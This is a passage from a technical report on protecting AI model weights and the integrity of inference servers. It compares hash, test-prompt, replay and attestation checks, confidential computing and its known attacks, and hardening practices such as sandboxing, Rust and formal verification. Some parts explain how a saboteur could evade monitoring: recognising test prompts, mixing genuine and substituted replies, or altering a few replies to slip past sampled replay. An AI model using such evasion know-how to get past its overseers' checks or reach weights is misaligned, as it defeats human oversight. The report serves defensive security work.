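| Library code altered in memory | No | If many answers change | Yes, if the checked reply changes | Usually not |
| Engine replaced before it starts | No | If many answers change | Yes, if the checked reply changes | Yes |
| Customers' requests contaminating one another | No | Only by luck | Yes, if the checked reply changes | No |
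| Reply altered after the engine produces it | No | If the alteration affects the test | Yes, if the lab compares what the customer received | Only if it covers the software that altered the reply |
| Bug in approved software | No | If many answers change | Not if the clean machine has the same bug | No |
| Service slowed or stopped | No | Yes, if the lab times the replies | No | No |

#### Hashes

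A lab that hashes the weights only when it loads them would miss a later change in memory, so it would have to repeat the check while the server is running. This should add little overhead, because the accelerator already reads all its weights for every decoding step. But the lab would need a separate expected hash for each worker's share of the weights. The program that computes the hash must also run outside the intruder's control, because a compromised worker could report the expected hash without checking its weights.

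#### Test prompts

Test prompts work well for detecting faults that affect many requests. If a fault spoils 16% of replies at random, a lab that sends 20 prompts has about a 97% chance of getting at least one spoiled reply. If the fault spoils one reply in 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. The test also has to recognise the spoiled reply as wrong.

Faults often affect some customers more than others. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, routing was "sticky", according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of the company's account, so a customer who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it, while others might never see the problem. Test prompts from a single account could therefore have kept reaching a healthy server. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters in replies, which should catch a repeat of that particular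 bug.

An intruder might also recognise the tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a company secretly serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It proposes comparing the service's replies statistically with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model, but warns that a company could spot specially designed questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a company could mix genuine and substituted replies to make the difference harder to measure. A saboteur who controlled the gateway could do either, so a lab's test prompts should look like ordinary traffic.

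The lab is much better able than its customers to check the model being served. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many checking methods need the model's internal calculations or trusted measuring software, which people outside the company can't access. Lab staff can use both.

#### Replay

Replay is the most broadly useful of these checks because it covers real requests and doesn't depend on guessing which part of the stack has changed. GRIEF uses a version of it to confirm its findings. When a replayed reply differs from the original, GRIEF compares how likely the original and new tokens were at the first point of difference. It treats the difference as harmless if the original token was almost as likely as the new one, but if it was much less likely, something other than rounding probably changed the reply.

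This method would reveal contamination between customers, because the trusted machine can run each request alone. Anthropic's prototype for checking its production outputs uses a related principle.

Replaying every reply would take a lot of compute. If a lab instead checks 1% of replies at random, a saboteur who alters one reply has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but one who alters 300 has only about a 5% chance. Replay is therefore much better at catching a lasting campaign than a single well-chosen change. The lab also has to log the request as the customer sent it. If an intruder changes the prompt before it is logged, the trusted machine will reproduce the same bad answer.

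#### Attestation

Attestation is most useful against someone who replaces the engine or a driver before the server starts. It generally records what the machine loaded, so it wouldn't detect a later bit flip or a flaw in code the lab had approved. GRIEF's attacks wouldn't change that record, because the servers were running the software their operators had installed.

Attestation can also fail when no one has tampered with the GPU. NVIDIA warns that a repair feature on some of its Hopper GPUs permanently switches off faulty parts of the memory. This changes the physical measurements that attestation checks, so a repaired GPU can fail the check with certain older drivers. Operators who rely on attestation need to be able to tell these failures from ones caused by tampering, or staff may get used to ignoring both.

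## What confidential computing protects and what it leaves exposed

Confidential computing, which includes attestation, runs programs in trusted execution environments. It protects weights fairly well against someone who controls the host machine. It protects them much less against someone who takes over the inference engine, because the engine usually runs in the same environment as the weights.

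### From an encrypted file to a running model

In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, a model starts up in five steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage.
2. The host machine starts the protected program. The hardware measures the code, which means it computes hashes of the startup code, the operating system and the program.
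3. The program sends a key service an attestation document containing these measurements and a temporary public key, all signed by the hardware.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this copy of the program can use it.
5. The program decrypts the weights in isolated memory and starts answering requests.

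The program is a general loader with none of the owner's secrets built in, so outsiders can inspect its code.

This arrangement helps protect against stolen credentials, which egress limits handle badly. A thief with the storage password would get only encrypted weights, because the key service gives the key only to approved programs. The thief could still keep the file and hope to get the key later.

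Whoever can change the key service's rules can also get the weights. If a lab keeps its keys with its cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account there could grant themselves permission to decrypt. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. A lab can run the key service on its own machine or inside the protected area, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both are hard to engineer. The lab also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw and receive the key.

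### Including the accelerators

Some accelerators have their own isolated memory, encryption and attestation. In the simplest design, only the accelerator can get the key to decrypt the weights, and software on the main processor passes along encrypted data it can't read. In another design, a protected program on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

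With NVIDIA's GPUs, the sensitive code and data normally sit first in a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the main processor, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's design. This virtual machine can also fully configure the GPU. The weights therefore depend on Intel's or AMD's protection as well as NVIDIA's.

An operator can also extend the processor's protected area to an accelerator that lacks these features. The hardware can allow only the protected program to communicate with the accelerator, or the operator can treat the whole virtual machine as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not completely secure, because data travels between the two chips unencrypted. Protecting a whole virtual machine also puts an operating system and its services inside the protected area, and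 any of these may have flaws.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will replace SGX, which can protect a single program, with TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Protecting a whole virtual machine makes it easier to run an existing inference engine unchanged, but harder to keep the protected code small.

### Three parties and two kinds of risk

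Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two, and the user wants to hide prompts and replies. The service provider, which runs the machines, wants to assure the owner and the user that it can't see any of this. When Amazon hosts Claude, the owner and the provider are different companies. A lab that runs its own servers is both owner and provider, so confidential computing mainly protects it from its own administrators and from intruders who gain their privileges.

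Each party also needs to know that the running program matches the source code it inspected, because whoever compiles the program could add a back door. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical.

The paper divides the risks into two kinds. Systemic risks come from flaws in the underlying technology, such as the processor or the encryption. A lab has to watch for these flaws and install fixes promptly, and RAND recommends that at SL5 it also employ experts to search for zero-days in these components. Introduced risks come from how the lab builds and configures its system. Examples include a debugging mode left on, an overly permissive rule for releasing keys, and a bug in the protected program. The paper counts flaws in outside libraries such as PyTorch as introduced risks because the lab chose to include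 those libraries, and better chips wouldn't remove these flaws.

For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, on three conditions:

- The hardware includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the protected area.
- The code inside is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit checks that it doesn't leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload requires.

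The last condition is especially hard to meet for a general inference engine, because auditors would have to review a lot of code and review it again whenever it changed. A signature shows that someone approved the code, but not that the code is safe.

### When the approved software has a flaw

The November intrusion at NEAR AI is the clearest real-world test of this limit, because the intruder used the SGLang flaw to run code inside protected hardware. NEAR AI said afterwards that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Nothing in its account suggests that the hardware failed.

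The company publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service so that anyone can verify what is running. But verifying that a server ran SGLang would not have revealed an undiscovered flaw in SGLang.

If the model had been secret, the intruder could probably have read its weights as well as customers' confidential requests, because the same server would have been using both. NEAR AI says it now examines its inference software as rigorously as the protected hardware.

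Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, also puts its inference server inside the protected area. Its *Security Model* covers malicious hosts, insiders, network attackers and attempts to substitute different code. The document lists side channels, deep physical attacks, traffic patterns and outages as remaining risks. Surprisingly, it doesn't list flaws in the inference server, even though customers' requests go straight to that software.

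Stronger privacy for customers can make the weights harder to protect. Cohere's customers encrypt their prompts, which only the protected virtual machine can decrypt. A gateway outside that machine therefore can't inspect a photograph or have a less sensitive machine decode it. Similarly, a lab can't compress or verify outgoing replies that it can't read. The lab could run the image decoder and the checks on replies in separate protected areas, but it would then have to secure the links between them.

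### Designs that could withstand a compromised engine

The table shows whether an intruder could read the weights in each of four designs, assuming the hardware works. "Request software" includes the API server and media decoders, and "model software" means the workers that run the model.

| Design | Intruder controls the host | Intruder controls the request software | Intruder controls the model software |
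|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Whole engine in one protected virtual machine | No | Often | Yes |
| Request and model software in separate protected virtual machines | No | No, if the link is safe | Yes |
| Only the accelerator can decrypt the weights | No | No | No, if the accelerator refuses unapproved programs |

Separating the software that handles requests from the software that runs the model looks like the most practical improvement. The virtual machine holding the weights would accept only simple inputs, such as tokens and pixels, and return only tokens. Its code would still need careful auditing, but there would be much less of it. A lab could probably build this with existing hardware, provided it avoided the kind of flaw that SGLang had in its link to encoder machines.

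Letting only the accelerator decrypt the weights would protect them better, but it is harder to do. An accelerator normally runs whatever program the engine gives it, and a malicious program could copy the weights. So the accelerator would have to accept only approved programs and hide its memory from the host. NVIDIA's usual arrangement doesn't provide this, because the virtual machine that runs the engine also controls the GPU. RAND has suggested a similar approach, using special hardware that never releases the weights.

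In theory, a lab could avoid ever decrypting the weights by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it isn't yet mature enough for inference at this scale and speed.

Egress limits remain useful with any of these designs. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the protected program can reach the outside world only through one predefined connection to the host, which is an obvious place for a lab to put the limit.

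### Attacks that need physical access

Researchers have repeatedly broken confidential computing's protections by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. This attack also requires control of the server's software.

Two such attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from October 2025, works with the DDR5 memory in current servers and needs less than $1,000 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described an attack whose parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. An attacker can install the device in minutes and then carry out the attack entirely in software.

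AMD usually responds that physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology, SEV-SNP. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD gave the same answer about another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also considered TEE.fail out of scope, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had all called Battering RAM out of scope.

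The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to this position in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what such hardware is supposed to protect against. He is right if a lab distrusts its cloud host or sends its model to a customer's building. Physical attacks matter much less if the attacker is a stranger sending malicious requests. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also points out that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically.

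However, guarding one data centre may not be enough. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can extract the keys that sign attestation documents, then run AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. DDRop can forge attestation on Intel TDX. If a key service accepted a forged document, it could send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine the attacker controlled, even if nobody had entered the lab's data centre. A lab can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to particular machines that it has registered and guards.

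Fixing the underlying problem will probably take new processors. *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM partly to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Changing this requires new hardware. DDRop works because the processor doesn't check whether encrypted memory is up to date. Chip designers left out this check so they could protect the large memories of cloud servers.

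These attacks also create a problem for RAND's first condition. AMD explicitly excludes physical attacks from what its processors are meant to protect against, so a lab that wanted to reach SL4 with them would have to provide much of the physical protection itself, for example with locked cages and inspections for tampering.

### Attacks that need only software, and side channels

Two attacks on AMD's confidential computing technology in November 2026 did not require physical access to the server. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both require control of the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, which starts the computer, and a device such as a graphics card.

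The Mior attack can read and change protected memory and forge attestation. It worked in all 1,000 attempts, but the researchers tested only one processor and changed its BIOS first. The Skyfall attack recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. The researchers had changed that machine to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could use another known technique instead.

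AMD treated Skyfall and Mior as flaws to fix. It listed corrections dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the platform updates in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Operators then have to get the updates from their server makers, so some machines could remain exposed for a while.

An intruder who escaped from a virtual machine and took over the host might be able to use Skyfall. Mior would be harder to use because of its BIOS requirement. Both attacks are more useful to a dishonest cloud company, which already controls the host and its BIOS.

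Another weakness is side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through timing. TDXRay lets a host track which parts of memory a protected Intel virtual machine uses, though this is far from reading the weights. AMD reviewed the work for possible effects on its own products and described the techniques as known and out of scope (AMD, *TDXRay*). NVIDIA's design also leaves side channels and physical attacks out of scope.

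Attestation can also fail to establish which machine a user is connected to. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user's software had verified a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It mainly threatens users' data, but a lab designing a key service should check for similar mistakes.

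### Performance and current use

Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing on a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and encrypted links between them, with confidential computing on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard software without the right settings lost 30–40%. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, but they say NVIDIA found a similarly small slowdown.

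Most of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from encrypting communication, since the calculations take about as long as before. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simplified test that needed 181 commands to produce each token, each token took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software recorded the commands in advance and submitted them together, the slowdown was only 4%.

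The benchmark doesn't establish the overhead for the largest models. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a multi-terabyte model like Anthropic's would need more than one such server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle under confidential computing. They also assumed the hardware was secure.

Protected mode switches off GPU profiling tools because they could leak data from memory. Engineers would then have less information for diagnosing faults, which could be a drawback for a lab that has already spent weeks tracing them in its serving stack.

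Cohere and NEAR AI already offer inference with confidential computing, and Apple, Google and Meta use protected hardware for some private AI features. Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have said that they serve their main models this way. The existing services show that the technology works in production, but most advertise user privacy, which a service can provide without keeping its weights secret.

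### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant to protect model weights when customers run a lab's models on their own infrastructure. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer". The lab signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine that proves it meets them.

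Each launch uses a single-use challenge, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation document. The lab can also withdraw access later, which should stop the broker from releasing the key again but can't recover copies of the weights that someone has already made.

The public demonstration doesn't test the hardware protection. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. These tests show developers that the code follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence of security on a real server.

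OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Even on real hardware, the broker can't distinguish a genuine machine's signature from a valid one made by an attacker who has extracted that machine's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

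## Which other hardening practices the evidence supports

Confidential computing doesn't fix flaws in the software a lab has approved, so the lab also needs ordinary security practices that remove those flaws or limit what an intruder gains from them.

The evidence for these practices varies a lot. For a few, someone has measured a fall in the number of flaws. Others would probably have interrupted a real intrusion, although the intruder might then have tried another route. The rest, including much of what RAND recommends, depend on expert judgement. RAND used 32 interviews as a primary source for its recommendations, and not every expert supported all of them.

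### Formats that can't carry code

An operator can eliminate unsafe deserialization by replacing pickle with a format that holds only data. Meta chose JSON, and Modular chose msgpack, which is more compact. For weights, many developers now use safetensors, a Hugging Face format that stores numbers and a description of their layout but no executable code.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is good evidence for removing code from data files. One of the two flaws the attacker used was in a feature that let a dataset supply its own loading code, much as some models do in vLLM. Without that feature, the attacker would have had only the other flaw, in how the company processed a dataset's configuration. OpenAI's agents also used an unsafe deserialization flaw inside OpenAI's own network. Nobody seems to have measured how much safer formats reduce attacks, but the technical argument for them is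 strong, because a program that reads JSON rebuilds only text, numbers and lists.

The main drawback is having to rewrite software that already works. According to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026), vLLM's developers decided not to fix the flaw in their older engine, because the fix was "fairly invasive" and the engine was already off by default. They told anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM, which checks that each message comes from a trusted sender, needs less rewriting, but an attacker who takes over a trusted sender can pass that check.

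A few uses of pickle are also easy to miss. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an effort by the security firm Trail of Bits to find bugs in open-source projects with AI tools. Its list of findings includes a high-severity report about pickle in vLLM's worker processes, which hold the weights. A safe format also doesn't help when a model's architecture needs its own code, because someone still has to read that code before running it.

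### Closing ports and authenticating internal traffic

vLLM's security guide tells operators to block all incoming connections except those to the API server, and to let only trusted machines reach the internal ports. It also recommends putting a proxy in front of the API server that forwards a short list of permitted functions and blocks everything else. The proxy makes up for the gaps in vLLM's own password check. A development mode adds much more dangerous functions, and the guide says never to use it in production.

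The attacks on Ray clusters are the clearest examples of incidents that closed ports would have prevented, because attackers could reach only the clusters that operators had left open to the internet. A firewall rule takes very little effort to add, so operators have no good reason to leave these ports exposed.

A firewall doesn't protect a server from the machines it lets through, however. According to The Hacker News, any machine that could still open a connection could use the LMCache flaw to run code. An intruder on an unimportant internal machine might be able to connect, and so might a customer who can trick the server into making requests on their behalf. For the second problem, vLLM's guide describes how operators can list the sites from which the server may fetch media and refuse redirects to other addresses.

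Authentication closes more of this gap, because each program has to prove its identity before another will accept its messages. Oligo Security recommends it for all ZeroMQ connections. It slows communication somewhat and requires a lot of key management. PyTorch's developers left authorisation out of their communication library for performance reasons, according to vLLM's guide. Anthropic's decision to sign all its internal token traffic suggests that a frontier lab can manage at least some of this overhead, though tokens are far smaller than the cached data that passes between workers. No public incident shows clearly that authentication would have stopped an attack on an inference server where a firewall had failed, so the case for adding it rests mostly on expert judgement.

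### Decoding media in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can do only what its task requires. A media decoder only has to read one file and return pixels or sound samples. It doesn't need the weights, any credentials, other customers' files, or a network connection apart from the link that returns its output.

I expect this to be among the most valuable protections for a lab that accepts images and video, but there is little direct evidence.

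No published study appears to measure how many attacks a decoder sandbox stops. Google changed many other things about Android while it was splitting up the media code, so its experience doesn't show how much that change helped. A sandbox also doesn't help if the vulnerable decoding happens outside it, as in the iMessage exploit of 2021.

The overhead is modest for photographs. A 12-megapixel picture grows from a few megabytes compressed to about 36 megabytes decoded, so the link has to carry roughly ten times as much data. Video is harder, so an operator would normally have the sandbox pick out the frames the model needs and return only those.

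A sandbox also needs limits on memory, time and the size of its output. Many of the vLLM reports from Trail of Bits describe requests that make the server turn a small image or video into an enormous amount of data. Such a request can use up the machine's memory without escaping the sandbox. Some of this expansion happens in the code that prepares pixels for the model, so the limits have to cover that code too.

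The most serious failure is an escape from the sandbox. If the sandbox is an ordinary container, a flaw in the host's operating system can allow one. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier, and a separate physical machine is stronger still. Neither helps if the program on the other side of the link will run code it receives, as SGLang's program would.

### Memory-safe languages

Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors by checking how a program uses memory, both before and while it runs. The best measurements for any practice in this section come from Android. The Hacker News reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, as Google moved new development to Rust and other safer languages. In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

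*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) also compares the two kinds of code directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Media code was among the worst parts of the system, and Google (2022) named it as an example of components with more than one vulnerability per thousand lines.

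The Rust estimate is weak because it rests on a single flaw, and people have had far longer to search the older code. But even if Google had overlooked another 99 such flaws in its Rust code, the rate would still be 50 times lower than for C and C++. These figures measure flaws rather than attacks, though attackers need flaws to exploit.

The one near miss was a buffer overflow in a decoder for AVIF images. The bug was in a block of code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers turn off some checks. Such blocks contain about 4% of Android's Rust code. Google caught the bug before release. Android's memory allocator would also have made the bug impossible to exploit. The allocator puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have hit one and crashed the program. This kind of allocator also protects C code, so a lab can use one now without rewriting its decoders.

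Rewriting existing code in Rust takes the most work. Once developers know Rust, the new code may actually be easier to maintain. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ ones. Labs also don't have to do all the rewriting themselves. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has already replaced its PNG decoder with one in Rust.

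Replacing video decoders will take longer, because they are large and depend on hand-tuned code for speed. Even Android still has dangerous media code. In March 2026, Google fixed a flaw in its media codecs that allowed remote code execution without any action by the phone's owner, according to Android Faithful. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors. One Trail of Bits report describes a request that stops vLLM's engine through its newer front end, written in Rust.

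### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A narrow credential gives a program access only to what it needs, and a short-lived one soon stops working. The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence for narrow credentials. The original flaws gave the attacker access only to machines that processed datasets, but the attacker collected credentials there and used them to enter several other clusters.

Short credential lifetimes would have helped less at that stage, because OpenAI's agents spread within hours. An intruder who still controls a server can also request a new credential whenever the old one expires, as the server itself does. Short lifetimes are more useful against credentials that leak and are found later, such as those the agents found in a public dataset.

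Engineers have to work out what access each program needs, and a mistake can stop a service or prevent it from restarting. If the system that issues credentials fails, everything that depends on it may fail within the hour. Credential policies can also narrow access only so far, because a worker has to read its share of the weights while it is serving customers.

### Patching before attackers arrive

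One step of the intrusion in OpenAI's July incident used a Linux kernel flaw that was already public, so faster patching might have removed that step. The attack on Sysdig's decoy, about half a day after GitHub listed the LMDeploy flaw, also supports patching quickly.

Official deadlines allow much more time. A 2021 directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave civilian federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), allows 14 days to install high-risk and critical updates. These are reasonable minimum standards for a wide range of organisations, but a lab that used the full two weeks to fix a flaw customers could reach would be taking a large risk.

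AI is likely to shorten the time attackers need to write exploits. In the Firefox experiment, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Mythos started from known crashes in one JavaScript engine, so its success rate against a model server may be quite different.

Maintainers now have far more reports to deal with. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that the model flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects, and that Anthropic sees checking, disclosing and fixing them as the new bottleneck. Trail of Bits similarly says that finding bugs is now the easy part. Its project had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and developers had merged fixes for 466 of them. The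 total includes reports that reviewers later closed, so some of the others may not be real bugs.

An operator can't treat all of these flaws as emergencies, and severity ratings from AI tools are a poor way to choose among them. Help Net Security describes 27 findings, 14 of which had the wrong severity rating, nearly always too high. An operator of an inference server would do better to start with flaws in code that a customer's request can reach, then fix those that would help an intruder get from there to the weights.

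Each update carries some risk of breaking the service, and restarting a large model takes time and accelerators. A lab can limit these problems by updating a few servers first. Being able to switch off a feature at once also helps. In the vLLM case, an attacker could run code only on a server with a video model, so an operator who could stop serving that model would have had a temporary defence while testing the fix.

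Patching fails when no patch exists, as was the case for LMCache and SGLang when researchers disclosed their flaws. It also fails when nobody knows that a server contains the flawed code, as could easily happen with OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg. A list of every library in each container, including those that other libraries bring with them, would help operators find such code.

### Fuzzing and other searches for bugs

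Kilian and Ingram (2026) say OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. This is strong evidence that fuzzing finds bugs, but weaker evidence that it makes software secure, because attackers can't use many of the bugs and the count doesn't measure how many dangerous ones remain.

Quite a few serious flaws survive expert review and fuzzing, as the H.264 flaw in FFmpeg did. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code that had been through years of both. One was in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Anthropic says Claude first tried fuzzing it without success, then found a lead by reading the code's change history.

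Fuzzing and AI code review work best together. A fuzzer can run millions of inputs with little compute and prove that a crash is real, while an AI model can find a mistake that a developer fixed in one place but left in another. Neither replaces tests of how requests interact, such as GRIEF's.

Computing is a small expense for a lab. Staff time is a larger one, because someone has to maintain the test programs and fix what they find. In July 2026, Google began combining OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches. This should help, but a developer still has to decide whether each patch is right.

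### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can establish, within stated limits, that a program never fails, whereas fuzzing can only show that it fails on some input. The programmer specifies exactly what the program should do, and a small, trusted piece of software checks every step of the proof that it does so.

Formal verification used to take far too much work for ordinary software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and verifying CompCert, a C compiler, took about three.

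 The same 2026 article says human effort had always been the bottleneck.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported a much faster approach in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They worked as follows:

1. They took existing fuzz tests for open-source libraries. Each test feeds data into a library through one particular entry point.
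2. They turned each test's expected result into a precise statement about the compiled program. It should exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement.
4. Rocq, a proof checker, verified each step.

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used XML library libexpat. Rocq checks the proofs, so people don't need to read them, but they do need to read the statements and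 the description of the computer on which those statements depend.

For the inputs and programs they cover, these proofs give a far stronger guarantee than any other practice here. They would suit a media decoder well, since its job is to process a hostile file without crashing or corrupting memory. But several limits matter for an inference server:

- The proofs apply to particular entry points. A server may use the same library in a way that no test covers.
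- They cover programs that do one thing at a time. An inference engine does many things at once, and some of its worst bugs come from that.
- They describe programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with a model of how Linux behaves. Most servers use x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.
- The 64-megabyte limit is ample for most photographs but not for a long video.
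- Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the fixed version.

The processor limit may not last. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering the complete behaviour of an x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library inside it. Two security companies produced the proof by combining AI models with expert guidance, and they believe it is the first of its kind to be published.

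A proof can also be correct while the system around it has a flaw. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The overflow was in the runtime, the code that supports every program written in the Lean language. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs answered that nobody had found a bug in the parts it had verified. Even if that is right, a customer who installs the libraries also gets the unverified parts.

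Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part of verification is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but the examples above support their claim. A lab could start by verifying a small program with a simple job, such as the one that checks pixels and tokens before they reach the machines holding the weights.

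### What the official guidance recommends

Government guidance supports several of these practices. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from the NCSC, CISA and agencies in other countries, advises developers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency with CISA, the NCSC and others, recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines and strictly isolating the storage that holds weights. In SP 800-218A (2024), NIST, the US standards institute, asks developers to protect weights from unauthorised access and changes.

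vLLM's guide agrees with the agencies about separating networks and giving each component as little access as possible. It is more useful to an engineer on the details, because it names the connections and functions that need protection. But its guide for version 0.16.0 doesn't recommend decoding media in a separate sandbox, which is a significant omission given the video flaw that vLLM had fixed shortly before.

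This agreement is mildly reassuring, but some of the same agencies signed both joint documents, so it isn't independent confirmation. None of the guidance measures how many attacks its advice prevents.

### A flaw in a video decoder

Suppose a customer uploads a video that exploits an unknown flaw to take control of the decoder. In an ordinary vLLM installation, the customer can probably then read the weight files, use the server's credentials and contact other internal machines.

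Now suppose the lab decodes each video in a new virtual machine on a separate server. The attacker controls a program that holds only the attacker's own video, with no weights or credentials to steal. Another machine has already fetched the file, so the virtual machine has no internet connection, and the attacker can't easily receive stolen data or send new instructions. When the job ends or takes too long, the lab deletes the virtual machine and anything the attacker left in it.

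The attacker can still choose what the decoder returns. If the next machine accepts only a grid of pixels of a limited size, and checks that size itself, the attacker can do little more than submit a strange picture, which any customer can already do. If the next machine accepts pickled objects, the attacker may be able to take over that machine too, and the sandbox loses most of its benefit.

A more capable attacker might use a second flaw to escape from the virtual machine to the server beneath it. That server could hold other customers' uploads, so the lab would have a serious privacy incident. To get the weights, the attacker would still have to break into another machine, getting past firewalls and authentication without useful credentials. Egress limits would then slow the removal of a large model.

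Each of these steps also gives staff a chance to notice an attack. A decoder that crashes repeatedly on one customer's files, or tries to open a network connection it never needs, should trigger an alert. Once the lab knows about the flaw, it can stop accepting that video format until it has a fix.

The separation provides most of the protection in this example, although the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for memory-safe languages. A lab can also set up the separation much sooner than it can replace FFmpeg.

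### How the practices compare

| Practice | Flaws addressed | Strength of evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only formats for messages and models | Unsafe deserialization; code hidden in models | Moderate: would have closed one of two flaws used at Hugging Face | Bugs in the new format's reader; models that need their own code |
| Closed management ports | Internal services open to strangers | Strong: would have prevented the attacks on exposed Ray clusters | Intruders on machines the firewall trusts |
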